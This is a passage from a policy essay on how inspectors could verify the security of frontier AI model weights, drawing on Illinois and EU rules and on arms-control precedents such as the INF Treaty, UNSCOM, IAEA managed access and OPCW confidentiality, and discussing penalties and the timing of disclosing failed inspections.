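| Illinois, audits from January 2028 | Publish a framework and follow it | A private auditor every year | The framework, an audit summary and a redacted report | 72 hours, on the same condition |
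| EU, enforceable since August 2026 | Adequate cybersecurity; the code adds specific protections | The Commission or its experts | A summary, where needed to limit risk | Five days under the code, with or without injury |

Britain has no comparable law. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. An independent check could test whether a model helps people build weapons, but not how well the company guards the weights. If the negotiators want both, they will have to write weight security into the text and choose an inspector whom the United States and China, both G20 members, would accept.

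### An auditor, an agency or an international body

Three kinds of inspector could do the work, and each would convince a different audience.

| Inspector | Source of its access | Who would probably believe it | How secrets could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | A contract, or a law like Illinois's | Customers, insurers and investors | Staff who later join a rival developer; theft of the auditor's files |
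| National agency | A statute | The public at home, and some allies | The country's own intelligence services; hackers who break into the agency |
| International body | A treaty | Other governments | Staff who secretly report to their home country |

Private auditors can start soonest, and they can pay enough to attract people who understand the systems. But a foreign government would doubt them because they depend on fees from the companies they examine, and because their own government could give them secret orders.

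A national agency can compel a developer to admit inspectors, and it can test the defences with methods that only an intelligence service knows. But a rival country would put little trust in its verdict.

An international body could be trusted more, but it would need a treaty first and would struggle to recruit. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, with senior engineers at leading AI developers, who may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than some single training runs cost. Governments might still refuse to pay an inspector several times what they pay their own ministers.

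### What governments have chosen before

Arms control offers some evidence about the kinds of inspectors that governments accept. The Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, keeps a database of 99 verification arrangements in treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In April 2026, about 60 people spent two days searching the database for lessons about AI.

Who carried out inspections depended heavily on how many countries were in the treaty. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Watches?* that when a treaty had two parties, they inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. In treaties with more members, governments inspected each other in 53 per cent of arrangements and used an international body in the rest. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two governments can arrange visits to each other, but hundreds of mutual visits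 would be very hard to coordinate. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

International bodies also ran nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections, in which inspectors follow up a suspicion of cheating, although they ran only 21 of the 99 arrangements overall. About 43 per cent of their arrangements included challenges, compared with 5 per cent of those that governments ran themselves. International inspectors tended to get access to whole areas, while governments that inspected each other got a closer look at particular items. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international bodies also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often.

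*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for how thorough their verification was, and treaties between two rivals scored highest. The top three were START I, New START and the INF Treaty, all between Washington and Moscow, with scores between 54 and 59. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members and no agreed verification system, scored 19. Agreements on dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The Americans and Soviets each had enough power to demand thorough inspections from the other.

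These are quick studies with small samples. Wan and colleagues also decided themselves how to weight the score, and a treaty earns points just for having more mechanisms. More seriously, the database records what treaties provided for, so it can't show which inspectors caught more cheats. It does suggest that the United States and China, if they negotiated anything, would probably negotiate mutual inspection. For model weights, that would mean admitting inspectors from the country most likely to steal them.

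The INF Treaty suggests how a rival might inspect a site without learning its secrets. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They were looking for a missile too big to hide in a small vehicle, so they could work from the gate without touring the production lines. A rival's inspectors could likewise stay at the edge of a weight enclave, checking walls, outgoing cables and departing disks, and leave the inside to inspectors the developer's government trusts more. But a disk is much easier to hide than a missile, so they would have to search people as well as trucks.

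The studies make different recommendations. Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing their own developers and build an international inspectorate over the longer term. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation that relies mainly on continuous monitoring and visits sites when something looks wrong. They would also let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have not used their right to demand one when the suspect had a powerful ally. For weights, a broken seal or a burst of outgoing data could also be a trigger. Wan and colleagues, who are more doubtful, expect deep access to AI systems to be harder to justify than access to weapons, and think checks on leading models will stay selective.

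### When inspectors worked for somebody else

Developers and governments have good reason to fear inspectors, because inspectors have spied before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own. Governments lent it specialists, whom they usually kept paying, and the United States supplied photographs from U-2 spy planes.

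UNSCOM destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, and in 1995 its questions about imports of bacterial growth medium helped force Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. Its inspectors also watched suspect sites between visits, using cameras that sent pictures to Baghdad by radio.

In March 1999 Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians who worked on this camera network had hidden eavesdropping equipment in it without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. UNSCOM had also run its own eavesdropping operation to find out how Iraq was hiding material from inspectors, so inspection and espionage were already hard to tell apart.

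The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and the eavesdropping made that accusation true. But Iraq also had its own reasons to keep them out, so nobody can say how much the eavesdropping changed. No UN weapons inspectors worked under a disarmament mandate in Iraq again until November 2002. The replacement body, UNMOVIC, employed its staff directly, and its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors.

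For AI, the camera network is a more worrying precedent than the inspectors. A data centre could escort an inspector throughout a two-day visit and search their bag, but a monitoring device would stay for years, with power and an outgoing connection, and the technician who repairs it could change what it does. The network taps proposed for data centres would carry the same risk.

Spies can also steal from honest inspectors. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in a car next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. If one organisation collects confidential reports from many sites, spies can target that organisation instead of each site.

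The EU is already building such a collection. Developers that follow the code must send the EU's AI Office a report describing all their security measures for a model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The code's drafters expected it to apply to five to 15 companies. A hacker who broke into one office in Brussels might therefore learn how most of the world's leading developers protect their weights. The office can specify a secure channel for delivery, but it also has to keep the reports safe afterwards.

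### Managed access to nuclear sites

Nuclear inspectors and their hosts follow established procedures to limit what the inspectors learn. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which the agency adopted in 1997 after failing to detect Iraq's secret nuclear work, gives inspectors access to many more places than ordinary safeguards do. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working.

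In return, the host may ask for managed access. Article 7 of the protocol allows this to stop the spread of knowledge useful for making bombs, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The host might cover a machine, route the inspectors around a workshop or stop them from photographing a control panel. It can tell the IAEA in advance where it will want such limits. The arrangements must still let the inspectors do what is needed to give credible assurance that nobody is hiding nuclear material or activities there.

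This works because inspectors can usually answer their question without learning the secret. An inspector who wants to know whether a hall contains undeclared centrifuges doesn't need the dimensions of the declared ones. If the host covers too much, the inspector can ask to check another way, such as by swabbing the floor or looking through a doorway.

Managed access would protect a model's architecture and training methods quite well, but it would be harder to apply to the security plan. Under the protocol, physical protection is one accepted reason to limit a nuclear inspector's access, but it is the very thing an inspector of weight security needs to examine. If Article 7 were copied word for word, a developer could cite physical protection as a reason not to show its alarms. An AI agreement would need a narrower rule that lets the developer hide how a defence works but requires it to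 let the inspector see the defence tested.

### Confidentiality in the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to the commercial problem, because its inspectors visit private factories that belong to competing companies. Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, staff of the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW must tell a country at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that country. Inspectors should take away as little information as they can, and the OPCW stores what it keeps, as far as practicable, in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant.

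If a secret leaks, the OPCW's director-general investigates and can discipline the employee responsible. In a serious case, the director-general can also waive the employee's immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission handles disputes between a member and the organisation. But under the annex, the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. A chemical company might accept that, since one stolen process rarely destroys a business. An AI developer that could lose a model worth billions of dollars would want an insurer or a group of governments to guarantee compensation, though even full compensation wouldn't make the weights secret again.

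The treaty lists measures that a host may take to protect its secrets in a challenge inspection. Most would work in a data centre with small changes.

| Measure in the treaty | Possible version for weight security | What the inspector can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Clear whiteboards and desks of research notes | Doors, badges and who is in the room |
| Cover sensitive equipment | Cover the labels and screens on server racks | Seals, cables and locks |
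| Log off computers | Leave on only the screen for the access-control system | Who has permission to export weights |
| Analyse samples only for listed chemicals | Scan servers only for agreed software flaws | Whether those flaws are present |
| Let inspectors choose some of the buildings | Let inspectors choose some of the rooms | Whether the chosen rooms match the declaration |
| Admit only one inspector to certain areas | Send one inspector into the enclave | The inside of the enclave, without a second witness |

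Each measure limits what the inspector can find. If inspectors may enter 16 of 80 rooms, they have a one-in-five chance of finding a single room that holds an undeclared copy of the weights. Four visits, with rooms chosen at random each time, raise that chance to about 59 per cent, provided the copy stays where it is. A host that knew it could keep inspectors out of 64 rooms might risk hiding a copy.

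The time limits would need to be much shorter too. After a challenge team reaches the country, the host can take up to 108 hours to let it inside the perimeter. The team can watch the exits in the meantime, which helps when the evidence is a tank of nerve agent. But an AI developer could use that time to wipe its disks, change its settings and write new logs. The right to challenge may also go unused, as no country asked for such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

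### Four replies to the spying objection

Supporters of inspection say careful rules can reduce the risk of leaks, and they usually start with using cleared staff. Vetting can reject people with obvious debts or foreign ties, but it is far from perfect. If one cleared inspector in 100 secretly worked for a foreign service, a team of five would include at least one spy about 5 per cent of the time, and a pool of 40 people who take turns would include at least one about 33 per cent of the time. Developers should therefore prefer small, stable teams.

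Vetting works differently between rival governments, because an American security clearance would alarm a Chinese developer. The host usually wants a right to reject individual inspectors instead, which the IAEA's agreements provide. Hosts can abuse this right. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, and the agency had to carry on without them. An agreement on weights could limit each side to a fixed number of refusals a year, so that neither could remove all the inspectors who knew where to look.

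On-site reading keeps documents from leaving, and Illinois developers may insist on it. It does little to protect ideas simple enough to remember. It also weakens the audit, because an auditor without notes may forget a detail, and a second auditor can't check the first one's work. Keeping the notes on the premises in a safe that opens only with both sides' keys would fix most of the harm to the audit, since the auditor could come back to them and a reviewer could read them there.

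Redacting the findings protects secrets from the public, but Illinois requires the developer to keep the original for as long as the model is in use plus five years. That at least leaves the secrets with the company they belong to. The Act also requires the auditor to list everyone who took part in the audit. If a developer publishes that list, foreign intelligence services will know whom to bribe or hack. The Act's allowance for cybersecurity redactions should let the developer remove the names, and it would be sensible to do so every time.

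A pass-or-fail report reveals the least, but it is also the least useful to someone deciding how far to trust the result, because a pass from a weak inspection looks the same as a pass from a thorough one. The inspectors could instead publish their method and the level of attacker they tested against, and keep only the details of the site secret.

None of these measures removes the risk, so inspection must prevent more thefts than it causes. Suppose a weakly defended developer has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year. If an inspection leads to repairs that cut this by two-fifths, to 12 per cent, but adds a 3 per cent chance of a leak that ends in theft, the total risk still falls to about 15 per cent. For a developer whose initial risk was 2 per cent, the same inspection would raise it to about 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but inspection should generally help most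 where defences are poor. Today's leading developers, at or below SL3, therefore have a lot to gain from it, while a future SL5 site would have much better reason to keep visitors outside the enclave.

### After a failed inspection

A failed inspection should lead to a repair, but current law does little to make that happen. In Illinois, the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue can afford these penalties. The Illinois Act doesn't let officials order a developer to disconnect a server or delete a spare copy of the weights.

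The EU's penalties are heavier, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an urgent case, the European Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. That would be a strong response to a dangerous product, but it wouldn't protect the weights, which would stay on the same badly guarded servers while the developer had less income to spend on securing them.

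International penalties are slower. The IAEA's board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement and reported the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2006. OPCW investigators concluded in April 2020 that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons, and members suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. A thief can copy weights in hours, so two governments would have to agree in advance on an immediate response.

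The immediate steps should depend on what the inspectors find. If a vetting record is missing, the developer could have a month to supply it. If a live test shows that one engineer can export weights alone, the developer should suspend all exports the same day and resume them only after testing the fix. If there are signs that an intruder has already got in, the developer should cut outgoing network connections, change the keys and preserve the logs. Stopping a large service by mistake would be expensive, so the developer should be able to appeal quickly to somebody who can overrule the inspectors.

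A developer that expects a large fine for every weakness will stop looking for them, or will avoid writing them down. It would help to reduce the penalty for weaknesses the developer reports itself and keep the full penalty for those it conceals.

### What a failure notice tells a thief

Publishing a failure puts pressure on the developer and warns customers who have trusted it with their data, but it also shows thieves which developer to attack. Suppose a hacking group has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights of each of four developers, and a 40 per cent chance of stealing those of a fifth. If the group can mount only one serious operation and picks its target at random, its chance of success is 12 per cent. If a regulator announces which developer failed, that chance rises to 40 per cent until the developer fixes the problem.

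A regulator should delay publishing inspection results so that the company has time to repair any flaws. Software researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. The delay should be the same for all results. If a regulator published every pass within a week but held each failure for 90 days, anyone could identify the failures on the eighth day.

The Illinois Act could have this problem. A developer with a good audit report has every reason to publish it at once, while one with a bad report will probably use all 30 days, so a thief could look for the developers that publish late. Redactions can reveal almost as much, because the developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. If a company says it cut three pages about weight storage for cybersecurity reasons, and its rivals cut nothing there, that is a useful hint. Developers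 could avoid this by agreeing to remove the same sections every year, even when those sections contain only favorable findings.

The delay also has to end. A customer who keeps sending confidential data to a developer for a year after it failed inspection has a fair complaint, and so does a government that kept its side of an agreement because it believed the other side's weights were safe. Regulators could tell the affected customers early, in confidence.

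A completed theft, by contrast, should be reported promptly and confidentially to the government. The thief already knows about it, so the report doesn't help the thief, and it lets other developers check for the same weakness. The EU's code allows five days for this report. The three American states require one under their weight-theft clauses only if somebody dies or is injured. An Illinois developer may therefore be able to keep quiet about a foreign government that has copied its weights, even though from 2028 it will have to publish a summary of its audited weaknesses within a month.
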